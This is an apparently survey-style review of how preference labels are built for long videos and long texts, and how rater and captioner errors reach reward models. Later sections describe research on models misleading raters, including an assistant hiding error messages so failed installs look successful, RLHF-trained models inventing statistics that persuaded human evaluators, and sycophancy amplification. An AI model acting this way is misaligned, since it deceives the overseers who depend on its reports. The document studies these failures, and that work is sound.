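Video models usually receive a sample of still frames. If N frames are spread evenly over a video of length L, they are L / N apart. An event of length d that is shorter than this gap, and starts at a random moment, falls entirely between two frames with probability

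1 − d × N / L

For an event that lasts five seconds in a one-hour video:

| Frames | Gap between frames (seconds) | Chance of missing the event |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 112.5 | 96% |
| 128 | 28.1 | 82% |
| 512 | 7.0 | 29% |

The methods in this section mostly use between 32 and 512 frames, so they can easily miss brief events, such as someone pocketing a key or dropping a glass.

Frames also give a poor record of order and duration. If two events happen in the same gap, the frames don't show which came first. If an activity appears in exactly two consecutive frames 28 seconds apart, it may have lasted anywhere from 28 to 84 seconds. A single frame of a hand on a door doesn't show whether the door is opening or closing.

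A model that writes preference labels from sampled frames doesn't see what happens between them. If someone drops a glass between two frames and only one response mentions it, the model has no evidence of the drop and may well prefer the response that leaves it out.

### Captions in place of the video

The easiest substitute for watching a video is reading a description of it. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) had a language model score answers to questions about a video by comparing the answers with a detailed caption. They used the scores to create about 17,000 preference pairs for DPO. The scoring model had no access to the video, and the captions were also written by a model.

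The team reports that these scores aligned well with those of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. This is some evidence that scoring from captions lost little, but it doesn't show how often either model would agree with a person who had watched the video.

Later teams had mixed results with the method. *Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it raised the scores of the open model LongVA by 0.3 to 1.5 points on three tests. *VideoPASTA* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2025) reports results for four other models on seven tests, with scores falling in 23 of the 28 comparisons. Each team was comparing it with its own method, so neither had much reason to tune it carefully.

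Ahn and colleagues (2024) also relied on text, giving an AI judge captions of a video's segments as context. The judge compared two answers from the model, and its choices trained a reward model, according to *Oracle-RLAIF* (Shi, Glatt and colleagues, 2025). Captions of separate segments should cover a long video better than one overall caption, and they keep events roughly in order. They can still leave out an event within a segment.

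A response that correctly reports an event missing from the caption tends to lose, as it would if a rater judged it against a summary tree that omitted the event. If many captions leave out the same kind of thing, such as small movements or background objects, the labels will be consistently biased against responses that correctly report it.

One way to find out what captions lose is to have a model answer questions from the caption alone. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for captions from several models. With captions by Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, the answering model got 75% of questions right on the short videos in the Video-MME test, 70% on medium ones and 61% on long ones, which average about 40 minutes.

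That decline may be due to harder questions about long videos rather than to the captions. In results that Li and colleagues list, GPT-4o also fell from 80% to 65% between the short and long videos, and it was looking at frames. Captions have a clearer weakness with movement. On TOMATO, a test of reasoning about motion and the order of events, the answering model scored no higher than 36%, no matter whose captions it used. Those questions may also be hard for models that see the frames, but a caption-based label is a poor choice for judging answers to them.

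### Answers made with more and less of the video

Li and colleagues make one of two answers worse by withholding part of the video from the model that writes it, so they don't have to decide which answer is better.

One method starts by choosing a set of frames from a video. A model captions each frame, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes questions using only the captions. The model in training then answers each question twice. It gets the chosen frames for the preferred answer, and either frames from elsewhere in the video or only some of the chosen frames for the dispreferred one.

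In one example, the model was asked for the quotation below a mural and the name of the speaker. With the right frames, it copied out a long appeal and attributed it to John Lewis. With other frames, it answered "Forward, Warrior!", a phrase from another part of the video. In a second example, the model was given only some of the frames from an exercise video and left out several of the exercises. Pairs like the second penalize omissions, which labels based on excerpts rarely do. This is possible because the developer knows which frames the model wasn't given.

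The model sometimes answers badly even with the right frames, or well without them. GPT-4o-mini therefore reads the captions, the question and both answers, and removes a pair if the dispreferred answer is better, the preferred answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous. No person checks the result. This produced 10,000 pairs from 8,000 videos for LongVA, with the following scores:

| Training | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
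|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | 52.7 | 58.9 | 53.9 |
| Pairs without filtering | 52.5 | 60.1 | 53.6 |
| Filtered pairs | 54.2 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

More than half of the improvement on every test came from the filter, so the amount of video the model saw is a fairly noisy indicator of which answer is better, and a second check is worthwhile even if it uses only captions.

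The filter misses whatever the captions leave out, and each caption describes only a single frame. It can detect that an answer names the wrong colour, but not that it reverses the direction of a movement. The filter also uses only the captions of the chosen frames, so it misses cases where a later scene shows that the preferred answer is wrong.

### A known clip in a long sequence

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) build their own long videos in *LongVPO*. They note that detailed annotations exist mainly for short clips, while those for long videos are expensive and often incomplete or badly timed.

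The first stage joins several unrelated short clips and uses one as the anchor. The model writes a question about the anchor. Its answer from that clip alone is the preferred answer, and its answer from the other clips is the dispreferred one. During training, the model receives the whole sequence and learns to favour the preferred answer. This is the video counterpart of the short-to-long construction used for text.

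The label is reliable only if the question cannot be answered from any clip other than the anchor. A program therefore discards any clip that looks too similar to the anchor, and a language model can remove questions that are too general. Without the similarity check, accuracy on MLVU fell from 72.9% to 69.8%.

The second stage uses real long videos, already divided into scenes. The model captions each scene in turn, with the earlier captions as context. A language model then takes all the captions, writes a question that requires several scenes to answer, and lists those scenes. The model writes the dispreferred answer after receiving only some of the listed scenes, or none.

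*LongVPO* gives two accounts of how the preferred answer is made. In the description of the method, the model answers from the full video, but in the description of the experiment, it answers from only the listed scenes. The difference matters because a model that sees the full video can catch a relevant scene that the list omitted, though it may also overlook scenes in the middle. In a separate test, accuracy dipped when the team placed a short clip near the middle of a long run of blank frames.

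They used 10,000 examples in the first stage and 6,000 in the second, with no human labels on long videos. These are the results for InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | LVBench | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 62.7 | 67.6 | 61.1 |
| First stage, up to 128 frames | 49.4 | 65.4 | 73.5 | 64.2 |
| Both stages, up to 128 frames | 50.1 | 66.6 | 74.1 | 64.6 |
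| First stage only, up to 256 frames | 49.6 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 65.0 |

Most of the gain came from the artificial videos. Making those videos longer helped about as much as adding the second stage. The paper gives no error bars, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

This is probably because many benchmark questions are about one moment in a long video, and the first stage trains models to answer that kind of question. A sequence of unrelated clips has no plot, so it cannot teach a model to recognize when the last scene changes the meaning of the first. The second stage could teach this, but its questions cover only events that the captions mention, so the captions must include both scenes and the language model must connect them.

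### Answers with planted errors

To create preference pairs, Kulkarni and Fazli have a model answer a question about a video twice. The better answer comes from densely sampled frames. For the worse answer, they give the model fewer frames and instruct it to make a particular kind of mistake, such as misplacing an object, describing consecutive actions as simultaneous, or treating a car that reappears from another angle as a new car.

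The dataset began with 90,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers drawn from 3,000 videos. A language model that read only the text checked that each rejected answer contradicted the preferred one and that the preferred one fitted the question. After filtering, every model was trained on 7,020 pairs. Nobody watched the videos to confirm that the preferred answers were true. If a preferred answer misdescribed the scene, both answers in the pair could be false and the pair could still pass.

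GPT-4o audited a sample of 200 pairs and judged that 96% of the spatial errors, 92% of the order errors and 88% of the continuity errors in the rejected answers were of the intended kind. The audit does not show that the preferred answers were good.

The choice of planted errors also affects what the model learns. Training Qwen2.5-VL only on ordering errors raised its score on questions about time by 9 points but lowered its scores on actions and objects by almost 5 points each. Training on all three kinds of error raised all three scores. A real policy also makes kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant, and preference pairs built from planted errors don't directly correct those.

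The number of frames a model sees may affect its score more than training on preference pairs does. Kulkarni and Fazli allowed at most 32 frames per video to save memory, and their training raised InternVL2.5's score on LongVideoBench from 52.9 to 56.7. Huang and colleagues gave the same model up to 512 frames and measured 62.7 before any preference training. Other differences between the two set-ups may explain part of the gap, but either way, gains reported in different papers are not comparable.

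*Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (Blume, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) starts with human-written captions of short clips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet expands the captions into a detailed description, then adds one error at a time. Each version keeps all the earlier errors, so their quality ranking is known without a judge.

The reward model formula for pairs extends to such a chain. If the versions have scores r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, the probability of the correct order is the product, over every position i, of

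exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(rₙ))

With three versions scored 2, 1 and 0, this gives a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 ≈ 0.49. Training raises that probability, so the model learns that a description with one error is better than one with four, a difference that a split into good and bad would hide.

In a comparison on 100 videos, people 53% of the time preferred captions from a model trained this way to captions from one trained on the same chains without the order. With so few videos, that is weak evidence that the order helps. The errors in the chains replace details rather than remove them, so every version has about the same length and structure, and the model learns little about the error of leaving an event out.

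### Rewarding captions claim by claim

Gao and colleagues try to reward completeness as well as accuracy. Their method scores each caption directly, and training favours the highest-scoring captions among eight written for the same video.

A large model splits each caption into claims and checks every claim against the video. It then matches the supported claims to those in a reference caption by Gemini 3.0 Pro. Suppose a caption makes C claims of one type, such as claims about actions. S of them are supported, and M of those also match one of the R claims in the reference. A supported claim that is missing from the reference earns half credit:

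precision = (M + 0.5 × (S − M)) / C

recall = (M + 0.5 × E) / (R + 0.5 × E), where E is the smaller of S − M and R − M

reward = 0.7 × precision + 0.3 × recall

The full method averages over several types of claim and subtracts a penalty for length. The limit on E stops the model from raising its recall by listing many true but trivial details, as it did in experiments without the limit.

Suppose a caption makes 10 claims, of which 8 are supported and 5 match a reference with 8 claims. Its precision is 0.65, its recall 0.68 and its reward 0.66. Dropping the two false claims raises the reward to 0.77, as it should. But dropping the three true claims that the reference lacks also raises it, to 0.69, because the half credit each one earns is less than the caption's average credit per claim. In this example, the model therefore gets a higher reward for leaving out true events that Gemini missed.

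The results loosely fit that concern. On DREAM-1K, a test of how well captions cover a video's events, the method raised precision from 31% to 48% compared with imitation training alone, while recall fell from 39% to 36%. Using a single score for the whole caption gave 37% precision and 38% recall. Most developers would accept the small loss of coverage for so many fewer false claims.

No person checks the claims or the reference. If both the caption and the reference leave out an event, the omission does not lower the caption's score. A caption that correctly mentions an event can lose credit if the event falls between the frames given to the checking model.

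### Video models as judges

A model that looks at the video can use details that a caption leaves out. Shi, Glatt and colleagues have a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, rank several answers to the same question, and they treat its ranking as correct. The method needs no separate reward model, but it works only if the stronger model ranks well.

In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested five video models as judges by having them score other models' answers from 1 to 5. Video-LLaVA, an older open model, gave scores close to 4 almost regardless of quality, and its agreement with the reference scores was about zero. When two answers both get a 4, the scores provide no preference label. GPT-4o did much better, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses) of up to 0.60, depending on the kind of question.

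Adding judges did not help. When GPT-4o read weaker models' reviews before scoring, it agreed with the reference scores less than when it judged alone. Further training also made little difference to Video-LLaVA, which still gave mostly high scores.

The judges were compared with a group of language models that debated each answer using a reference answer but not the video. Human ratings would be stronger evidence. The clips average 22 seconds, so the test also provides little evidence about hour-long videos, where a judge has to find the relevant moment first. Newer models than GPT-4o may do much better on both short clips and long videos.

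Ahn, Choi and colleagues found in *ISR-DPO* that a video model judging its own answers tends to favour what sounds plausible over what is visible. It also prefers longer answers, so repeated rounds of training can produce wordy descriptions of things that never happened. The bias towards plausible answers matters more as videos get longer, because a judge that sees only a few frames from each minute has more gaps to fill with guesses.

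### Labels from people who watched

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes reward models trained on human judgments of video captions. People rate each caption from 1 to 5 and critique those that need correction. The reward model receives the video, the instructions and a caption, and learns to answer "yes" only if the human rating was 5. To keep the model from always giving the same answer, the training data balances corrected captions that earned a 5 with earlier versions of the same captions that did not. Each pair works like a preference label based on a human rating.

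A second reward model learns to judge critiques. For the faulty caption, it should accept a person's critique and reject the statement that no edits are needed. For the corrected caption, it should accept that statement and reject an invented complaint. On long videos, such critiques could point raters to events missing from the caption, as they point raters to omissions in text.

None of the other methods in this section had a person watch a long video and choose between two responses to it. But people have watched long videos for other purposes, such as writing the summaries for *Video ReCap* and correcting the answers in LVBench, whose videos average 68 minutes.

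A developer could turn the corrected LVBench answer key into gold preference labels with almost no extra work by pairing each correct answer with a wrong one, then test whether a video judge prefers the correct answer. This would provide up to 1,530 pairs about long videos, but none about whole-video summaries. To label summaries, people would have to watch the entire video, and the developer would need to record how they watched it. A log of playback speed and skipped passages would at least show which labels came from raters who never saw the disputed scene.

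## Which labelling errors reach the reward model

Every method described so far produces some wrong labels. A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so raters' random mistakes mostly cancel out. But if they all make the same mistake because none of them saw page 300, the reward model learns it as though it were a preference.

### Random slips

Suppose a share p of careful readers would prefer response A to response B, and each label then flips with probability e, regardless of what the responses contain. The share of labels that favour A is

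observed preference = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × p

While e is below one half, a preference above 50% stays above 50%, so with enough labels the reward model still ranks the two responses correctly. However, the preference looks weaker than it is. With p at 80% and e at 0.3, only 62% of labels favour A. The reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula is log(p / (1 − p)), so it falls from 1.39 to 0.49. Showing that A is better then takes six to nine times as many labels, depending on the statistical test.

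In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) measured this effect by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in part of a dataset of short conversations. For a reward model with 86 million parameters, the average reward gap halved when 16% of the labels were swapped, and for one with 2 billion, it halved at 33%. The formula predicts halving between these two values, at about 22% for an 80% preference and 25% for a very weak one.

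Developers usually test a reward model by how often it ranks new pairs correctly. This test showed little of the damage from swapping 10% of the labels, as accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar resilience, with an accuracy of 80% when a quarter of the training labels were randomized, 72% with three quarters and 53% with all of them. Some random labels are right by luck, so the share of wrong labels was lower than those fractions.

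Random errors can still do some harm. Wenbin Wu's reward models relied more on length as the noise increased, with the correlation between a response's score and its length rising from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped. Labels carry no information at that level of noise, and using the reward model trained on them to pick the best of up to 64 responses worked no better than picking at random. The scores of the chosen responses still rose as the number of candidates grew.

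Real labelling errors are also unevenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts typically cause more disagreement. In Wenbin Wu's experiment, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Reversing every label in a group is harsher than ordinary carelessness, but the result is still a warning for long inputs, where raters are least able to judge the close pairs.

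Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose labelling errors. Wenbin Wu had 50 people compare responses, then sometimes showed them the one they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They did not object in 91% of 200 such trials, and some wrote reasons that fitted only the rejected response.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows e can undo its effect on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for DPO. If L₁ is the loss for the label as recorded and L₂ is the loss for the opposite label,

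corrected loss = ((1 − e) × L₁ − e × L₂) / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over many random flips, this equals the loss that the unflipped labels would have given. At e = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about the correct labels. According to the guide, most real flip rates are between 5% and 20%.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tests several remedies for randomly flipped labels on conversations, Reddit summaries and general requests, with 20% and 40% of the labels flipped. The corrected loss assumes that every pair's label is equally likely to be flipped, so it can fail badly when raters tend to miss the same things.

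### Mistakes in the same direction

Suppose two summaries of a novel are equally good except that one contains an invented scene. The scene makes the summary livelier, and none of the raters open the chapter that contradicts it. If 70% of them prefer the summary with the scene, the reward model learns to score it log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than the other.

With 100 labels of this kind, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.42 to 1.27. With 10,000 labels, it runs from 0.80 to 0.89, so adding labels only makes the reward model's wrong estimate more precise.

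Other common safeguards backfire too:

- If three raters vote on each pair, the majority prefers the invention 78% of the time. With five raters it does so 84% of the time.
- A reward model that favours the invention agrees with 70% of new labels from the same raters, while one that correctly penalizes it agrees with 30%. A developer who chooses between them by this measure will keep the wrong one.
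- If the developer assumes a random flip rate of 20% and applies the correction above, the apparent preference for the invention becomes (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.6 ≈ 83%. The mistaken gap almost doubles, to 1.61.

Mistakes can reverse a preference even when most labels are correct, if they fall mostly on one side. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer the more complete of two summaries if they read carefully. When hurried, these raters overlook the omission and choose the other summary 45% of the time, while the remaining 20% choose against their own preference only 5% of the time. The more complete summary then gets 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 45% of the labels and loses, although only 37% of the labels are wrong. If both groups had made mistakes at that 37% rate, it would still have won with 58% of the labels.

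*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) used short conversations to compare random label flips with flips that favoured shorter responses. Dr.DPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO once the length-dependent flips reached 20%, but not when the flips were random. In another dataset with 20% of labels flipped at random, Dr.DPO scored 27.4 on an instruction-following test, compared with 25.1 for SimPO, a standard method.

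The researchers' own method, GAPO, held up best under both kinds of flip. It gives less weight to a pair if the model's preference between the two responses weakens sharply after a small, unfavourable change to the model's parameters. GAPO doesn't need an estimate of the flip rate, which probably helps. But the flipped labels in this test conflicted with many correct ones, so they may have been easier to detect than a mistake that every rater makes. Reweighting labels cannot add a penalty for invented scenes if no label in the dataset penalizes them.

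*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction in theory. It argues that reward models are likely to learn any shift that consistently favours certain wording or style, and that evidence from other kinds of machine learning gives little reason to expect a larger dataset to fix this.

### From a biased reward to a biased policy

Training the policy can turn a modest bias into a frequent habit. In the idealized version of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the probability of each response after training is proportional to

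probability before training × exp(β × reward)

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the policy invents a scene in 20% of its summaries at first, and the reward model gives those summaries an advantage of 0.85. The share with an invented scene rises to 37% at β = 1, 76% at β = 3 and 95% at β = 5, although only 70% of raters preferred the invention.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to study models that agree with a user's false belief. For each pair of responses, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them, the paper takes the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes raters' preferences exactly, the reward model gives agreeing responses higher scores on average whenever these log-odds are positive on average.

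Training can make invented scenes more common even when the reward model penalizes them on average. Suppose nine in ten invented scenes are subtle enough that 60% of raters prefer a summary containing one to an accurate summary, and the tenth is so absurd that 99% reject it. The average log-odds are then about −0.09, a slight penalty. Very light training would reduce inventions, but at β = 1 the share of summaries with an invented scene rises from 20% to 25%, because the policy nearly stops writing the absurd scenes, which raters reliably catch, and writes more of the subtle ones.

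In experiments with public reward models, Shapira and colleagues found that the average reward favoured agreeing with the false belief on 30% to 40% of prompts. As the number of responses to choose from grew, choosing the highest-scoring one led to more agreement on those prompts and less on the others. The questions were short, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their length.

The paper also derives the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement. It does not test this penalty, but it cites earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement. For a novel, the equivalent would be a reliable detector of invented scenes, and a developer who had one could use it to write the labels in the first place.

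### When the rater sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case in which the policy sees everything and the rater sees only part. Its main example is an AI assistant that installs software. The rater reads a log of the assistant's commands, but the assistant can hide error messages when it runs a command, so the log may not show that an installation failed.

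G is the true value of what the assistant did. The rater sees the log, considers what might have happened, and judges by the value they expect, G_obs. Even with unlimited comparisons, ordinary training recovers G_obs rather than G, so the best policy under this feedback is the one whose behaviour looks best to the rater.

For any behaviour, the rater can be wrong in two directions:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

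underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues then define two failures, neither of which requires intent, by comparing the trained policy with the truly best one. In deceptive inflation, the trained policy has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. In overjustification, it has a lower average underestimation error but is truly worse. For example, the assistant overjustifies if it fills the log with detail that the rater would rather not read to prove that an installation succeeded.

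Their main theorem assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same observation. Suppose the policy favoured by the feedback is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not among those the feedback favours most. Under the theorem, the trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the difference between its apparent and true value must be larger than the best policy's. That difference equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Either overestimation has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation has fallen, which is overjustification. The result also applies to DPO.

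The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about what the log leaves out, but such a rater would hardly need the log.

### The same failures with excerpts

Lang and colleagues' definitions fit a rater who sees a summary of a novel beside a few passages from it, although their work did not cover excerpts. The values below are invented for illustration. A trusting rater assumes a claim is true unless a passage contradicts it, and a suspicious rater assumes it is probably false unless a passage supports it.

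| Summary | True value | Value to a trusting rater | Value to a suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, including a slow build-up of resentment | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| The same summary with an invented scene | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Only events that a short quotation can prove | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The trusting rater prefers the summary with the invented scene and overestimates its value by 6 points, which is deceptive inflation. The suspicious rater prefers the summary of provable events and judges its value correctly. But the policy produces this summary, worth 7, instead of one worth 10 because the rater would have undervalued the better one, which is overjustification.

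Telling raters to be more careful can therefore replace one failure with the other.

The theorem would not apply directly if the passages were a new random sample each time. Random passages would sometimes expose an invention, though rarely in a 400-page novel.

### Modelling what the rater believed

If developers knew what raters believed when they gave each label, they could in principle work backwards to what the raters value. Suppose a real scene adds 2 points to a summary and an invented one subtracts 4. A rater who sees no evidence either way thinks the scene is real with probability 0.75, and so values it at

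0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−4) = 0.5

A developer who knows the 0.75 and observes the 0.5 still cannot recover the two values. They might be 2 and −4, or they might be 0 and 2, in which case the rater prefers inventions to real scenes. Lang and colleagues call this uncertainty the ambiguity and show that a policy trained on the wrong pair can do great harm.

The ambiguity in this example disappears if some raters see a page that proves a scene was invented. Their labels reveal the −4, and the developer can then solve for the 2. If the developer wrongly assumes a belief of 0.70 rather than 0.75, they get 2.4 instead of 2, which is a tolerable error. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, when there is no ambiguity, small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

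The researchers tested the idea in four versions of the software example, with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training produced a suboptimal policy in all four, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs produced the best policy in three. The ambiguity remained in the fourth version and in one of the three successes, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

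Real raters don't list everything that might have happened in a book, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes their beliefs in terms of features, such as how far a rater thinks a robot has grasped a ball. The ambiguity disappears if raters' beliefs across all the observations cover every combination of features that can occur. For summaries, raters would need to see some invented claims exposed and some surprising but true claims confirmed.

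The paper is theoretical and suggests using large AI models to approximate raters' beliefs. For long texts, this approach also requires the reward model to read the book, because even a developer who has learned that inventions are worth −4 needs the model to identify which scenes are invented.

### Training against hurried raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used questions with two answer options about QuALITY stories of about 5,000 tokens. The policy, based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, picked an answer and argued for it.

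They trained two versions of the policy, one with a general reward model and one with a task-specific reward model. The general model was trained on about 39,000 preference labels from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses to their own questions. The task-specific model was trained on human judgments of arguments about QuALITY stories. Khan and colleagues had collected those judgments for their work on debate.

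Then 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training. They had access to the story but only three minutes per question. The researchers had already removed ten recruits for low accuracy, particularly those who simply agreed with the model.

| | General reward model, before | General reward model, after | Task-specific reward model, before | Task-specific reward model, after |
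|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgments | 40.8% | 48.2% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (false positives) | 46.7% | 70.2% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

After training, evaluators approved the model's answers more often, by 9.4 percentage points with the general reward model and 6.0 with the task-specific one, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes in both cases, so reduced effort doesn't explain the change.

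The trained model was better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. In one case it made up statistics about the economics of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

In a similar experiment with programming, the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, and the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. False positives rose much less when Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers or programs, which supports their explanation that the flawed reward was responsible. They also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity, but the method, which had worked on a model deliberately trained to misbehave, did little better than guessing.

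### Whether the reward models saw the story

According to the list of inputs in Wen and colleagues' appendix, neither reward model received the story. The task-specific model received the question, the options, and the policy's answer and argument. The general one received a prompt and two answers. A reward model without the story can learn which arguments sound right, but it cannot check whether they are correct.

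Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, confirmed this from the code and found a second problem. The software had cut the input so short that the policy saw only the opening of each story. GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to determine the answer for 86% to 88% of questions. When the policy could not know the answer, it could raise its reward only by arguing better. In their rerun, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

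They then gave both the policy and the general reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text, but their results don't fully support this. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the effect did not return. The newer model or the new instructions may therefore have removed it. The missing text does seem to explain why the policy could not learn to answer correctly.

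They did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether people would have found the improved model's remaining mistakes more convincing. They also did not rerun the version with the task-specific reward model. That version is closest to the problem of long inputs, because its labels came from people who had not read the stories.

Chandna and colleagues report that the original team considers the missing information part of the design, since people in a hurry can't check a long text either. This is true of many raters, but the original paper presents its method as standard practice, and a developer who could give the reward model the text would normally do so. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, and better evidence about what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the text.

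Two of the debate experiments support the general concern, since training without an opponent taught models to persuade the judge but did not make its verdicts more accurate. Both used models as judges. Nobody appears to have tested a reward model that reads the whole text but learns from raters who did not, which is the case that matters most here. It might learn that raters usually prefer true claims and apply that rule even where the raters were fooled, but it might also learn exactly which false claims fool them.

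### Patterns across books

A mistake can be systematic for one book and still average out over many. If a summary tree wrongly reports a marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*, every rater who relies on it will favour responses that mention the proposal. Summaries of other novels will contain unrelated mistakes, so training on hundreds of books should not teach a reward model to favour marriage proposals. But almost every summary tree drops minor clues and slow developments, so the reward model can learn to penalise responses that mention them.

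Random errors in the aids that raters use matter less than consistent ones. A critique model's occasional misreadings will mostly cancel out, but if it usually criticizes ambiguous endings, raters who trust it will pass that bias on to the reward model. When a model writes the labels itself, its biases reach the reward model directly.

A reward model can easily learn a preference for length and confidence because it can detect both without the source text. Wen and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model trained on votes from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, wrote long responses of lower quality. They also cite evidence that people approve flawed responses when they sound assertive. A rater who can't check a summary has little else to judge it by, so these preferences are probably stronger for long inputs.

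A developer can measure a mistake that raters share by collecting gold labels for some of the same pairs. Suppose 70% of ordinary labels favour summaries with an invented scene, but gold labels from people who have read the books favour them in only 5% of a sample. The developer can then subtract the difference of 65 percentage points from the rate at which the remaining ordinary labels favour such summaries. With 200 pairs in the sample, the estimate would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. At four hours per gold label, labelling the sample would take 800 hours.

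Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered. *ABC-Align* (2026) applies it to preference labels, including in a simulation where each response has 20 random features and a biased teacher gives them slightly wrong weights. In the simulation, the researchers control the size of the bias and know the true preference exactly. With real books, a developer would first have to notice that invented scenes are a problem, or collect enough gold labels to find out.

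The table lists the main types of error. "Measured" means an experiment tested the point, usually on short texts, and "inferred" means the point follows from the mathematics or from related evidence.

| Error | Does it average out? | What the policy would learn | Evidence | Remedy tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Mostly (measured) | The right preferences, but more weakly and with some bias towards length (inferred) | The reward gap halved at 16% or 33% swapped labels in Wenbin Wu's experiment (measured) | Dr.DPO beat a standard method under random flips in Cho and colleagues' test (measured) |
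| Unseen omissions | No (inferred) | To leave out what is hard to find or prove (inferred) | Lang and colleagues' theorem, with no direct test on long texts | Critiques helped raters find about 50% more flaws in short summaries (measured), with an unknown effect on reward models |
| Unsupported detail | No (inferred) | To invent plausible evidence (measured, in a flawed setup) | False positives rose by about 24 points in Wen and colleagues' experiment (measured) | Accuracy reached 72% when Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story and made other changes (measured), with no human evaluation |
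| Errors inherited from summaries | Isolated mistakes do, shared omissions do not (inferred) | To report main events and drop slow developments (inferred) | Summary trees lose such details (measured), with no test of a reward model | Adding source passages improved merged summaries (measured), but nobody tested this on raters |
| Errors copied from an aid | Only if the aid's mistakes have no pattern (inferred) | To write whatever the aid approves of (inferred) | Raters followed aids that were wrong (measured), with no test of a reward model | Quotations without a verdict helped raters in one round but not in a later one (measured) |
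| Preference for length or confidence | No (inferred) | To write longer, more assertive responses (measured for length) | Training on StackExchange votes produced longer, worse responses (measured) | GAPO resisted a planted preference for short responses in Cho and colleagues' test (measured), with no equivalent test for confidence |
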